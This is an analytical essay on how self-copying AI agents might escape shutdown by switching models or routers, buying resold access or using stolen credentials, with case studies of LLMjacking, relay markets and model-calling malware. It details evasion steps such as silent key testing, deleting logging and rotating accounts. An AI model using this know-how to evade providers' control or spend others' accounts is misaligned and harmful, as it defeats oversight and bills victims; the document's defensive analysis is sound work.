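Banks and payment companies can cut off an agent's money. Cards are fairly easy to block, but cryptocurrency is harder. eggsyntax is unsure how difficult it would be to shut down a token that agents used, and agents might be able to move to new tokens faster than anyone could stop the old ones. A commenter objects that token payments are traceable and that an agent would have great difficulty hiding the trail. Blocking payments does not stop an agent that uses someone else's account.

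Finally, defenders can look for security flaws in the framework and use them to disable the agents. Attackers found many flaws in OpenClaw in its first weeks, but its developers were fixing them quickly. An agent may also be able to move to another framework, since its personality is stored in text files that other software can read.

eggsyntax expects the difficulty of a shutdown to range from simple to very difficult. The hardest case is an agent that uses an open-weight model and runs on a network like the one Moltbunker advertises. A partial shutdown might make matters worse. One commenter compares it to an incomplete course of antibiotics, which leaves the most resistant bacteria to multiply. Ordinary malware has recovered from large police operations. According to the essay, agencies from eight countries seized the servers of the Emotet malware in 2021, but it was spreading again within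 a year.

eggsyntax therefore wants companies to prepare before such agents spread. Hosting companies should plan how to detect servers that call models frequently, model providers how to recognise and block the agents' calls, and payment companies when to demand more proof of identity.

### How much control providers really have

In the discussion below the essay, eggsyntax argues that the first self-copying agents will probably do limited harm. Open-weight models were too weak for long tasks in March 2026, so such agents would need one of a few commercial models. Those models' providers would have "a very powerful point of intervention".

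The number of suitable providers matters because an agent with accounts at several providers survives until all of them are closed. If each provider independently has a 90% chance of finding and blocking the agent, the chance that all of them do so is about 73% with three providers (0.9³) and about 35% with ten. These percentages are illustrative, and providers could improve their chances by sharing what they find.

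One commenter argued that cutting off an agent's model access could not stop it if it could switch providers or fall back on its own model. Another was less worried at the time because an effective agent needed Claude Opus 4.6, which was expensive and rarely took the initiative, but expected open-weight models to match it within six to nine months, between September and December 2026.

Inference cost and provider control are both weaker limits on agents now. A light agent on Haiku 5.5 costs 26 cents a day, and the open-weight Muse Glimmer can run on a consumer GPU. It is less clear whether either model can manage long tasks without supervision. A cheap agent that fails to renew its hosting or loses its keys won't last long, whatever its provider does.

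Open-weight models weaken providers' control even when agents have no GPUs of their own. Any company with enough GPUs can offer such a model, subject to its licence, so if one company closes an agent's account, the agent may be able to use the same model through another.

Switching to a different model may not change the agent much. *Persona self-replication experiment* (April 2026) describes a persona that was copied from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. The original had trouble telling the copy from itself. The experiment concerned the persona's character, though, and a copy that sounds the same may still be worse at the agent's tasks.

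Routing services make switching easier by selling access to many companies' models through one account. The agent only has to change the model name in its request. The model's developer may see only the router's account, and would then need the router's help to block one agent without blocking all the router's customers. The router can see the agent's calls to every model and can stop them all by cancelling one key. Control therefore shifts to the router, and how useful that control is depends on how carefully the router checks its customers.

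According to *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude*, Anthropic's rules formally cover customers of cloud platforms and authorised resellers, as well as people who use Claude inside another company's product. But Anthropic still needs the platform, reseller or other company to identify the person or agent behind a request.

All these ways of switching require working credentials. An agent whose owner gave it only one key has to get another, and opening an account requires payment details and often passing a test designed to keep programs out. One of the essay's commenters found that almost none of the agents they had used could pass reCAPTCHA v2, a common test of this kind, without help. This was one person's experience in early 2026, and newer models may do better. But an agent may not need to open an account if it can find a key that somebody else has left exposed.

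## How attackers turn stolen credentials into model access

Someone who steals a working credential doesn't have to open an account, pass an identity check or build up a payment history, because the account holder has already done so. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking for the use of stolen credentials to access models in May 2024, when it published the first documented case.

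An attack can have up to six stages. The intruder obtains a credential, tests it, enables models the account doesn't yet use, gains wider permissions, sends many requests and eventually loses access. Some intruders skip a stage, for example because the stolen account already has the models they want.

### The first documented case

The intruder in Sysdig's case started with a web server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The flaw had been publicly listed since 2021. The intruder took cloud credentials from the server, used them to enter the owner's cloud account and tried to reach Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models.

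Sysdig also found the tools behind the requests. One script checked credentials against ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Another of the ten was OpenRouter, a routing service where a single working key could give access to many models.

The script tested for access without sending a real query to any model. For Bedrock, it sent a deliberately invalid request and read the error message. The service reported the mistake if the account could use the model and refused access if it couldn't. The model generated no text in either case, so the test added little or nothing to the owner's bill.

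The intruder also checked whether the account logged prompts and responses. Amazon's standard activity log records that a call took place but not what it contained, and customers have to turn on the fuller logging themselves. The script referred to a reverse proxy, a program that relays many users' requests through a pool of accounts. The proxy rejects Amazon keys from accounts with the fuller logging turned on. Sysdig took the proxy as a sign that the attackers planned to sell the access.

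Sysdig then estimated what an attack like this could cost. Amazon's initial limit for Claude 2 was 500,000 tokens a minute, and it applied separately in each region, a group of data centres. Input cost $0.008 per thousand tokens and output $0.024, so Sysdig used the average of $0.016. That comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, in one region. For four regions,

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day.

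This bill is an upper limit that nobody paid. An intruder would reach it only by using the whole quota in four regions, day and night, with equal amounts of input and output. The light agent's calls would have cost about $24,000 a day if they had used up the same quota. Using up the quota would also prevent the company from using its own models.

In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* raised the worst-case estimate to more than $100,000 a day because Claude 3 Opus cost two to three times as much to use.

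### Where the credentials come from

Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described several other sources of credentials in August 2026. Attackers search badly secured file shares and code repositories for API keys. They also buy developers' accounts from criminals who specialise in breaking into companies. They get passwords through phishing or with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and login tokens from a computer.

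More recently, some attackers have stolen credentials through npm, the public library from which JavaScript programmers download ready-made code. They publish packages that take credentials from a developer's machine and infect any other code the developer releases. Unit 42 names two such campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, and thinks the credentials from them could supply resellers for years. It doesn't say how many of those credentials give access to AI services.

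Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). They found that intruders most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. The credential could be a session token, an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, or a service-account key, which identifies a program instead of a person.

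A session token shows that a user has already logged in, so a thief who has one doesn't need the user's password or second login code. A group that Google calls UNC6993 ran a fake portal for joining a community of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in text that contained an active token.

Google described the theft of API keys from developers' computers in an earlier report, dated 8 September. According to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026), infostealers such as LUMMAC.V2 and ACRSTEALER now look for AI tools' configuration files. These files often hold paid API keys in plain text, so a thief can use the keys immediately.

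### Testing without setting off an alarm

An intruder with hundreds of keys needs to find out which still work, but a burst of activity could alert the owners. One group in the November report collected keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with tiny requests. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients, factures à un million* reports that these requests limited the model's answer to one token. At the price of Opus 5.5, one output token costs two thousandths of a cent, far too little to trigger an alert for unusual spending.

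A stolen cloud credential takes more checking than an API key, because it may give access to many services or to almost none. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) from the security company CrowdStrike describes an intruder who used a long-term access key to enter a cloud account in May 2026. The intruder first looked up which account the key belonged to. They then asked to create a server and a set of network rules in a trial mode, which reports whether the user has permission without carrying out the action.

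### Switching on models and raising permissions

Cloud companies don't make every model available to every account. The customer has to request access and, for some models, fill in a short form about the intended use. The attackers Sysdig described in May 2024 used models that the victims already had access to, but Sysdig warned that the request process was only a "speed bump" and that companies shouldn't rely on it for security.

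By September 2024, attackers were enabling models themselves. In one log that Sysdig published, Amazon accepted a request to enable a model from AI21 Labs. The attackers also tried to submit the form about intended use, but the attempts that Sysdig observed failed with errors.

In May 2026, the intruder in CrowdStrike's case first called the models without success, and one of the error messages showed that the account had not completed the form required for access. The intruder created temporary credentials for a session with administrator rights, which they named to look like an ordinary login. They then probably logged in to the cloud company's website and submitted the form there. After that, their calls to the models worked.

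CrowdStrike describes this as gaining elevated access, but it reports that the temporary credentials had the same permissions as the stolen identity. The owner had probably already given that identity very broad rights. The new session seems mainly to have helped the intruder use the website and disguise the activity.

Google and Mandiant found intruders who gained new permissions. One exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that companies use to route requests to different models, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. A group called UNC6993 entered a cloud account through a misconfigured service-account key and reached an AI service. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, the group then tried to create more API keys and enable other services, and it quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

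In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off when intruders broke in, and the intruders used stolen keys to turn them on. A business that has never used a language model can therefore receive a large bill for one, and it is less likely to be watching for such a charge. Another intruder signed victims up for pay-as-you-go agreements and chose the most expensive models.

Unit 42 found that an attacker with a privileged developer account can remove the billing limits a customer has set, create keys, and turn off usage alerts and logging. The provider's own limits are harder to remove. On Anthropic's Start tier, for example, a thief with a customer's key would still be stopped at the $500 monthly cap. The risk is much greater for a large company whose provider has set a high limit or no limit.

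In May 2024, some intruders checked for detailed logs and avoided accounts that kept them. By September, Sysdig had seen attackers delete the logging configuration instead. Amazon's standard activity log still recorded the calls, so a victim could count them but couldn't read the requests and answers.

### Heavy use

Once the models respond, an intruder has good reason to use them quickly, because the owner could revoke the credential at any time. Sysdig monitored malicious requests to Bedrock for several months in 2024 and usually saw hundreds a day. On 11 July, 61,000 came in three hours, and another 15,000 came on 24 July. Those two bursts made up about nine-tenths of the more than 85,000 requests Sysdig detected.

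The intruder in CrowdStrike's case sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or roughly 1,700 a second. The provider then automatically limited the account's request rate, known as throttling, without anyone having to notice the theft. CrowdStrike recorded only a small number of requests after that.

The models probably answered fewer than 200,000 of these requests, since the activity produced many kinds of error message. CrowdStrike thinks most of the requests came from customers of a resale service, because they varied in length and used many models in many regions. The intruder also sent very short requests, mostly to one large model in one region, apparently to check that the model was still available.

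An intruder in the November report got around rate limits by continually creating and deleting short-lived service accounts. Google calls this "burn and rotate", according to TechRadar, which adds that the intruder watched the victim's billing page to track the attack's cost. Rotating accounts can work only if the provider sets limits for each service account, so it wouldn't get around Anthropic's organisation-wide limits.

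Few of the published cases show what people did with the access. Sysdig could read prompts in 2024 because some attackers hadn't checked whether the account was recording them. About 95% of the prompts were for role-playing conversations; 80% were in English and 10% in Korean. One user was a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a project about chatbots, at a time when sanctions restricted legal access from Russia. More careful attackers avoided logged accounts, so Sysdig's sample may not represent them.

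One attacker wanted continuous output and asked a model to write a script that would keep several requests to Claude 3 Opus running at once, save the answers and start again whenever the model refused. The script had no tools and no task beyond collecting text, so it wasn't an agent, but it could have used a stolen account all day unattended.

A case that Mandiant investigated in 2026 came much closer to running agents on stolen access. According to ITmedia, the intruder entered a company's Google Cloud account with a GitHub token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder switched on Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, and installed LiteLLM and the AI agent system Manus. They then opened the installation to the internet and searched the company's databases for more API keys.

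The same intruder connected a model to the company's documents, requested a larger NVIDIA GPU quota and started several large servers, all at the company's expense. ITmedia describes the result as the attacker's own autonomous AI system. The case shows that an intruder can host agents this way, but ITmedia doesn't report how many agents ran or for how long.

The early role-play and the later agent system fit a change that Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, described in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*. She said users had gone from college homework to building attack tools in about 24 months. But her example of an attack tool used a model server open to the internet, so the tool's operator didn't need a stolen credential.

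### What it cost the victims

The first published figures were estimates, but by 2026 investigators had recorded charges of a similar size or larger. Google and Mandiant saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some incidents. The total reached $1 million at some organisations before the intruders lost access, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which quotes their report.

In one case, an intruder who supplied keys to a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. Help Net Security puts the victim's token costs at nearly $1 million. That is almost $2 a call, about nine times the cost of a light-agent call on Opus 5.5, so the intruder's calls must have been much longer or used more expensive models, or both.

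Unit 42 also reports charges of nearly $1 million after attackers found exposed credentials and connected them to a resale service within minutes. Unit 42 uses the plural "cases", so it is unclear whether the total covers one victim or several. In *AI Token Jacking*, Smith treats it as one incident.

In its announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) claims that the attack had "large-scale financial and operational impact", but Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, points out that the report contains no final bill. The number of requests CrowdStrike measured isn't enough to calculate one. If all 200,000 had succeeded and been the size of the light agent's calls, they would have cost $44,000 on Opus 5.5 but only $1,100 on Haiku 5.5.

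| Source | Figure | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, May 2024 | $46,080 a day | Estimate from quotas and prices |
| Sysdig, September 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | Estimate for a more expensive model |
| CrowdStrike, May 2026 | Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes | Measured requests, with no charge given |
| Unit 42, August 2026 | Nearly $1 million | Charges in one or more investigated cases |
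| Google and Mandiant, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026 | Over $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total | Charges in investigated cases |
| Google and Mandiant, reported by Help Net Security, November 2026 | Nearly $1 million from over 500,000 calls | Charges to one victim |

Adding these figures together would be wrong because the rows may overlap. The Jet Night victim could be one of the organisations whose charges reached $1 million, and neither Google nor Unit 42 names the companies involved.

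Some press reports also make the attacks sound faster than the evidence shows. TechRadar writes that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, but the passage it quotes about UNC6993 says only that the charges grew "quickly". The report's general comparison with cryptocurrency mining describes large spikes "in a matter of hours".

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products or services and have a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. Unit 42's report, for example, ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. Google also has a stake as a cloud provider, since it earns money from model use and may have to handle billing disputes. But these companies can examine logs and bills that independent researchers rarely see.

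Their cases are also likely to be unusually expensive, because a company has more reason to call in investigators about a $1 million bill than a $500 one. None of the reports gives an average loss or the share of stolen credentials that intruders used. Jamie Collier of Google's Threat Intelligence Group said the company had seen only a few incidents at the start of 2026 and that an "ecosystem" was now emerging, according to Infor.pl. That suggests rapid growth, although closer investigation may account for some of it.

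Customers report smaller sums. In *Google AI Studio API key compromised*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer describes charges of about 830,000 rupees, roughly $9,000, for an image model in less than two hours. Another had spent hours setting up alerts and budgets but learned of a $6,486.81 charge from their bank. Nobody has independently checked these claims, but the customers weren't selling security products.

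The charges in the table could exceed victims' final losses, since a provider may cancel part of a bill. Unit 42 says victims can do very little to recover the money and that the cost could bankrupt a small business. It gives no refund figures, so the amount victims eventually paid is unknown.

### How the access ends

An intruder usually loses access when the owner notices the charges and revokes the credential. This may take a while if nobody monitors usage, because many providers let an account keep spending and send the bill at the end of the month or other billing period. Okta, which makes login systems, reports that some providers step in themselves, logging users out of hijacked accounts and removing their payment cards.

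Revoking the original key may not be enough to keep an attacker out. In some of the intrusions in the November report, the attackers created extra accounts to return through, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. The intruder in the Gemini Enterprise case also created a service account with editing rights and copied its key out of the company's cloud. The owner has to find and close all of these accounts and revoke any API keys the intruder made with them.

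An intruder who uses few tokens may keep access for longer. Morin told IT Brew that a company might notice someone using 2 billion tokens a day but miss an attacker who used far less. A light agent uses about 2.4 million tokens a day, roughly one eight-hundredth of 2 billion, so it could go unnoticed on a large company's account as easily as a forgotten agent.

The published cases can't show how common this kind of abuse is, because most of them were discovered through a sudden rise in requests or charges. Resellers are easier to catch because they send many customers' requests through the same stolen accounts. Jet Night announced several outages to its subscribers, and Google thinks victims probably caused them by revoking their keys. A service like this needs a steady supply of newly stolen keys to stay in business.

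## The market that resells stolen model access

A stolen company account can often make far more model calls than the thief needs, and it may stop working at any moment. Selling access brings in money quickly. Help Net Security reports that Google expects criminals to prefer resale to cryptojacking, which uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, because resale pays sooner and the victim still covers the bill.

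Buyers can get this access without breaking into a company, passing a provider's identity check or paying the official price. Someone who wants to run many agents could therefore avoid much of the control that providers have through accounts and billing.

### How a reverse proxy works

A seller wants many customers to use the stolen credentials without seeing them, because a customer who had one could copy or resell it. Sellers usually do this through a reverse proxy, a relay between the customers and the model provider.

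*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how relays of this kind, including legitimate ones, handle a request. The customer's software sends the request with a key that the relay's operator issued. The relay checks the key, picks a provider account from its pool, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. It passes the answer back and records how many tokens the customer used. To connect an agent, its owner only has to enter the relay's address and the key from its operator in the agent's framework.

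The provider sees a request from an account it already knows and can't tell which of the relay's customers sent it, and the customer sees only the relay.

Pooling also avoids the spending limits on individual accounts. Anthropic's Start tier has a cap of $500 a month, while a continuous agent on Opus 5.5 costs about $19,000 a month without caching. A relay could spread the agent's calls over 39 Start accounts. If the owner of one account revoked the key, the relay could send the calls through the others until they reached their caps. Spreading the calls over more accounts would also add less to each victim's bill, which makes the theft harder to notice.

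The software is free. Willison (2026) notes that most relays run on one-api or its more actively developed offshoot, new-api, both legitimate products for balancing requests across a pool of credentials. Finding either on a server therefore doesn't show that the credentials in it are stolen.

Operators can add new models quickly. In *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (February 2025), Sysdig described a proxy that held 55 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024, and proxy operators offered it within days. They offered DeepSeek's next model, R1, the day after its release in January 2025. Once a proxy has a working key for a provider, adding that provider's new models takes little more than listing their names.

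### From sex chatbots to organised resale

Some of the earliest known customers wanted chatbots for sexual role-play. In *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (October 2024), the journalist Brian Krebs described an experiment by the cloud security company Permiso, whose researchers deliberately exposed an Amazon key and recorded how people used it. Over two days, they logged more than 75,000 requests, nearly all for sexual role-play and some involving child sexual abuse. The requests cost about $3,500, or less than 5 cents each. The researchers concluded that somebody was running a chatbot service on stolen cloud accounts.

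Microsoft sued a group of resellers it calls Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) names four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected customer credentials exposed in public sources and used them to access accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own. Some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and users generated prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. A model provider that has trouble blocking every stolen key can sometimes shut down the relay that resells access, which cuts off all the relay's customers at once.

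By the end of 2025, one operation had organised the supply in stages. Pillar Security, which studies attacks on AI systems, set up honeypots (decoy servers that looked like badly protected AI services). The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December and January. Pillar Security called one of the campaigns Operation Bizarre Bazaar.

Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation in which one set of machines searched the internet for AI services that anyone could use without logging in, and a second set tested whether those services answered properly. A marketplace called silver.inc then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. Attackers began trying to use an exposed service within hours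 of its appearance in public scanning results.

This operation didn't always need a stolen credential. A company's chatbot or gateway may hold a valid key and pass on requests from strangers, so a reseller can use the key without seeing it. Techzine attributes all 35,000 sessions to Bizarre Bazaar, but Pillar Security says in its own account that they came from several groups. One of the others was looking for servers that connect models to company files and databases, and by the end of January it accounted for 60% of the attack traffic. The number of sessions is therefore a poor measure of how much access silver.inc had to sell.

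Google's November 2026 report describes a further division of labour, in which some criminals break into companies and others run what Google calls LLM mixers. The mixers pool the stolen access, measure each customer's use and sell subscriptions. According to TechRadar, Google saw two separate groups working together this way in one investigation. In another case, the attacker registered a web address similar to that of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to route the company's model access to a resale service called newapi.pro.

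### Jet Night

Jet Night is the LLM mixer with the most detailed public figures. It sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month and claimed to offer the most advanced models. Google puts the price of a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250. One of Jet Night's suppliers ran up nearly $1 million in charges to a victim in under eight hours by making more than 500,000 calls at almost $2 each.

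On Opus 5.5, $2 would pay for roughly 450,000 input tokens and 9,000 output tokens. The average request in Permiso's experiment cost less than a fortieth of that $2. Coding agents with long histories could make requests that large, but Google hasn't published what Jet Night's customers were doing.

Jet Night would have needed almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to pay for those eight hours of use. Google concludes from the low price that the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. The link to a victim's bill is much stronger evidence than the price, which is weak evidence alone because other resellers claim to undercut the providers by collecting free credits.

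Some sellers try to make up for repeated outages like those at Jet Night. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, they offer "guaranteed access" and replace blocked accounts for free. That helps a customer who is there to enter the new login details, but an unattended agent would have to notice the failure and enter them itself, or wait for someone to do it.

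### Relays that don't depend on break-ins

Most of what is known about the wider relay market comes from China, where American models are often unavailable. Matt Lenhard's article on the market drew mainly on a Chinese forum thread, according to Willison. Lenhard describes relays, also called transfer stations, that forward requests to American models and often charge much less than the official price.

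skybrian-links' *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* quotes his list of supply methods. Some operators open accounts automatically to collect free credits. Others use prepaid cards with a fixed balance, pay with stolen cards, or ask the bank to reverse the payment after they have used the tokens. They also send customers' requests through support chatbots that will answer anything.

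Only part of this market involves stealing from an account holder. The account's owner gets the bill when an API key is stolen, while a stolen card leaves the cardholder, the bank or the provider with the loss. A relay that collects free credits takes them from the provider, usually by breaking its terms and sometimes by giving false details. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also describes businesses that resell customers' unused quotas, which may be legal even where the provider prohibits it. Other businesses supply phone numbers for sign-up checks or create fake credentials. A relay may use several of these methods, and a buyer generally can't tell which one provided the access for a given answer.

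Okta's *free tokens for sale* examined a service called Poison Claude. Its operators openly advertised that they pooled accounts with bonus credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gave new customers, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. At those rates, a $100 credit would bring in only $5 to $15, so each account had to cost them less than that. Okta thinks they probably obtained the accounts through fraudulent registration.

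Poison Claude took payment in cryptocurrency and gave customers an API key and instructions for connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 user accounts, 872 of them active. A similar service, Ecomagent, claimed to rely on credits for start-ups and also had fewer than 1,000 users.

The Chinese market appears to be much larger. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracked together received 3.6 million visits a month, although one customer can make many visits and an agent using the API may make none. The market has price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes, and one directory holds a daily lottery for API keys. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the customers. Most customers probably want a model for ordinary work that is cheap or that they can't otherwise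 get, so the size of the relay market is a poor measure of criminal demand.

Lenhard expects stricter identity checks to move the abuse elsewhere, especially to companies that build products on top of a model. If he is right, providers could succeed in closing fraudulent accounts while the owners of badly protected chatbots pay for more of the traffic.

### What the access costs

The table applies each seller's advertised discount to the cost of running the light agent on Opus 5.5. The comparison is approximate because the offers date from different months and some sellers listed older models.

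| Source of access | Advertised price | Light agent, per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, without caching | Official price | $317 |
| Anthropic, with caching | Official price | $71 |
| silver.inc, reported by Techzine | 40–60% off | $127–$190 |
| Jet Night, reported by Help Net Security | About $60 a month | $60 |
| Poison Claude, reported by Okta | 5–15% of the official price | $16–$48 |
| Transfer stations, reported by ChinaTalk | As low as 10% of the official price | $32 |
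| Underground markets, reported by LB.ua | Up to 97% off | $10 |
| One relay package, quoted by skybrian-links | About 2% of the official price | $6 |

The last row needs a correction. Lenhard found a package that gave $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, and his article converts this to about $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent. That would make the relay far more expensive than Anthropic. The package price instead matches about 0.13 yuan for each dollar of credit, which is just under 2 US cents at about 7 yuan to the dollar.

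For a light agent, these savings are often too small to matter. With caching, the agent costs only $11 a month more on an official Opus 5.5 account than on Jet Night. On Haiku 5.5, even without caching, it costs about $8 a month at the official price, less than nearly every offer in the table. Its owner would have a better reason to use a reseller if they needed a stronger model, lived where the provider didn't sell access or wanted to stay anonymous.

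An agent running continuously on Opus 5.5 costs about $4,200 a month with caching, so a reseller's $60 plan would cut the bill by almost 99% if it were really unlimited. Okta found that some sellers limit the number of requests but not the tokens per request. That would suit an agent that sends very long prompts, but a reseller with a shrinking pool of keys has good reason to slow down or remove its heaviest users.

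Criminals also buy whole accounts. Google's September report found that the numbers of buyers and sellers of AI accounts had risen sharply on the underground forums Google watches, and that average prices had more than doubled during 2026, according to ITmedia. Demand was highest for commercial models such as Claude and Gemini and for coding agents such as Devin. Demand probably grew faster than supply, since prices rose while more people were selling, though buyers may also have been choosing more valuable accounts. Google's Jamie Collier said that personal accounts sell for little on these forums but company accounts are worth paying for, Infor.pl reports.

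### What the buyer gets

A relay can advertise an expensive model and send requests to a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three relays with the official APIs and found inconsistent behaviour and signs that some were misrepresenting their models.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose questions that the official models usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong, then asked each question five times through the relay and through the official API. Seven of the ten low-priced relays gave results noticeably different from the official API's for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

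The worst result came from a low-priced relay whose "Claude Opus 5" answered about 41% of the questions correctly, while the official model answered all of them correctly. The relay may have substituted another model, but hidden instructions or different settings could also lower the score. The researchers picked questions that would expose a weaker model, so an agent using that relay wouldn't necessarily fail 59% of its tasks.

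The test would have missed some substitutions. When Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that answered a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, it detected the substitution only 4% of the time. One relay matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round of tests but had fallen about 25 percentage points behind it when the team repeated them 11 to 18 days later. A person might notice that the answers had become worse, but an unattended agent could keep acting on them.

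Five relays reported thousands more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. For one short question, the official count was 36 tokens and three relays reported about 4,400. Wu and colleagues could check the bill at only one of the five, and that relay charged for the extra tokens. That many extra tokens would increase the light agent's input by about 9% per call, although most of the extra tokens were cheaper cached tokens.

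These relays may be better than the criminal ones, because Wu and colleagues included only services with public prices that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and excluded those that required cryptocurrency. They also didn't investigate whether any of the access was stolen.

A relay's operator can read everything that passes through it, even when the connections on both sides are encrypted, because the relay has to decrypt each request before forwarding it. Tom's Hardware's *chinese grey market sells claude api access at 90 percent off* warns that coding agents routinely send private source code and details of login systems to the model. ChinaTalk reports that relay logs may now be traded for uses ranging from training other models to targeted fraud.

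An OpenClaw agent sends its persona files and saved notes through the relay along with its current task, so the relay's operator could collect most of what is needed to copy the agent. The operator could also take any passwords or payment details in the conversation.

The operator can also change the model's replies. The framework normally runs the commands in a reply whether the model or the relay wrote them. Anyone who sells model access to an agent could therefore take control of the agent and any files and accounts it can reach. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites research by Liu and colleagues that found relays in real use altering tool requests or stealing secrets.

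Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies to harmless coding and setup requests. However, four relays returned requests to use a harmless dummy tool after the researchers had disabled tools, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the relays or the models had produced these requests. The researchers also gave the relays no passwords to steal and ran no commands, so a relay that attacks only valuable targets could have passed. An agent's owner can reduce the danger by setting the framework to run only commands on a fixed list, though this also limits what the agent can do.

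### Whether agents buy access themselves

People already run agents on resold access, as Poison Claude's instructions for Claude Code show. None of the published investigations identifies an autonomous agent that found a reseller, paid it and connected itself. TechRadar describes the closest case in Google's report, an intruder who ran agents and public reverse proxies on access taken from a victim. That intruder supplied stolen access and did not need to buy it.

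John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, says attackers combine agents with stolen tokens to gain an advantage of scale over defenders. He argues in *Google 威脅情報小組警示：LLM 劫持正興起*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, that cutting off the stolen tokens would protect the public from large numbers of cheap autonomous attacks. In his account, people rather than agents still obtain the tokens.

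The steps of a purchase wouldn't stop a capable agent. Okta found that many sellers ask for no personal information and accept cryptocurrency, and the customer then receives a key that works like any other. An agent with some money and permission to edit its own configuration could probably do this more easily than open an official account. It would still have to find a seller that delivered what it promised, and Okta also encountered a vendor with a history of defrauding customers. If an agent has already bought access this way, the seller may not know, because an anonymous payment followed by API calls looks much the same from a person or a program.

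## Malware and hijacked agents that use someone else's model

Malware is better evidence than a record of API calls because investigators can take a copy apart to see which model it calls, what it requests and whose credential it uses. They can then judge how much the model decides on its own and whether anyone has used the software on a real victim.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

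Malware usually contains all its instructions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes the first malware the group had found that gets some of its instructions from a language model while running.

One of them, PROMPTFLUX, uses an API key written into the malware to send Gemini requests for code that would hide it from antivirus software. In one version, the request was for Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. A copy doing this would make 24 calls a day, half as many as the light agent, and the calls would probably be much shorter, so the cost would be trivial. PROMPTFLUX was still an experiment. In some samples its developer had switched off the function that updated the program, and Google found that the malware couldn't yet compromise a device or network.

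In 2025, APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, in real attacks against Ukraine. The malware was disguised as an image generator while it sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. The model returned Windows commands for collecting system information and copying documents. PROMPTSTEAL ran these commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

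PROMPTSTEAL had very little autonomy. Its developers had already decided what to steal and written the prompts, so the model only had to turn the prompts into commands.

It is also unclear whether the model access was stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the malware "likely" used stolen API tokens. The malware analyst Fishbein, in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, treats it instead as an example of free access, in which case no account holder would have been billed. She notes that the security company Splunk reported no credentials in the program, and that anyone can open a free Hugging Face account without a payment card. Such an account allows a few hundred requests an hour, which would be plenty for a program that needs only a few commands.

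### Why a built-in key is a weakness

Anyone who gets a copy of PROMPTFLUX can extract its key and report it to Google. Once Google revokes the key, every copy that depends on it loses access to the model, wherever it is running. Those copies can then follow only the instructions they already have.

A shared key also becomes easier to notice as the malware spreads. If 10,000 infected computers each made one call an hour, the account would receive 240,000 calls a day. The attacker could divide the calls among many keys, but would then need a supply of keys and a way to distribute them.

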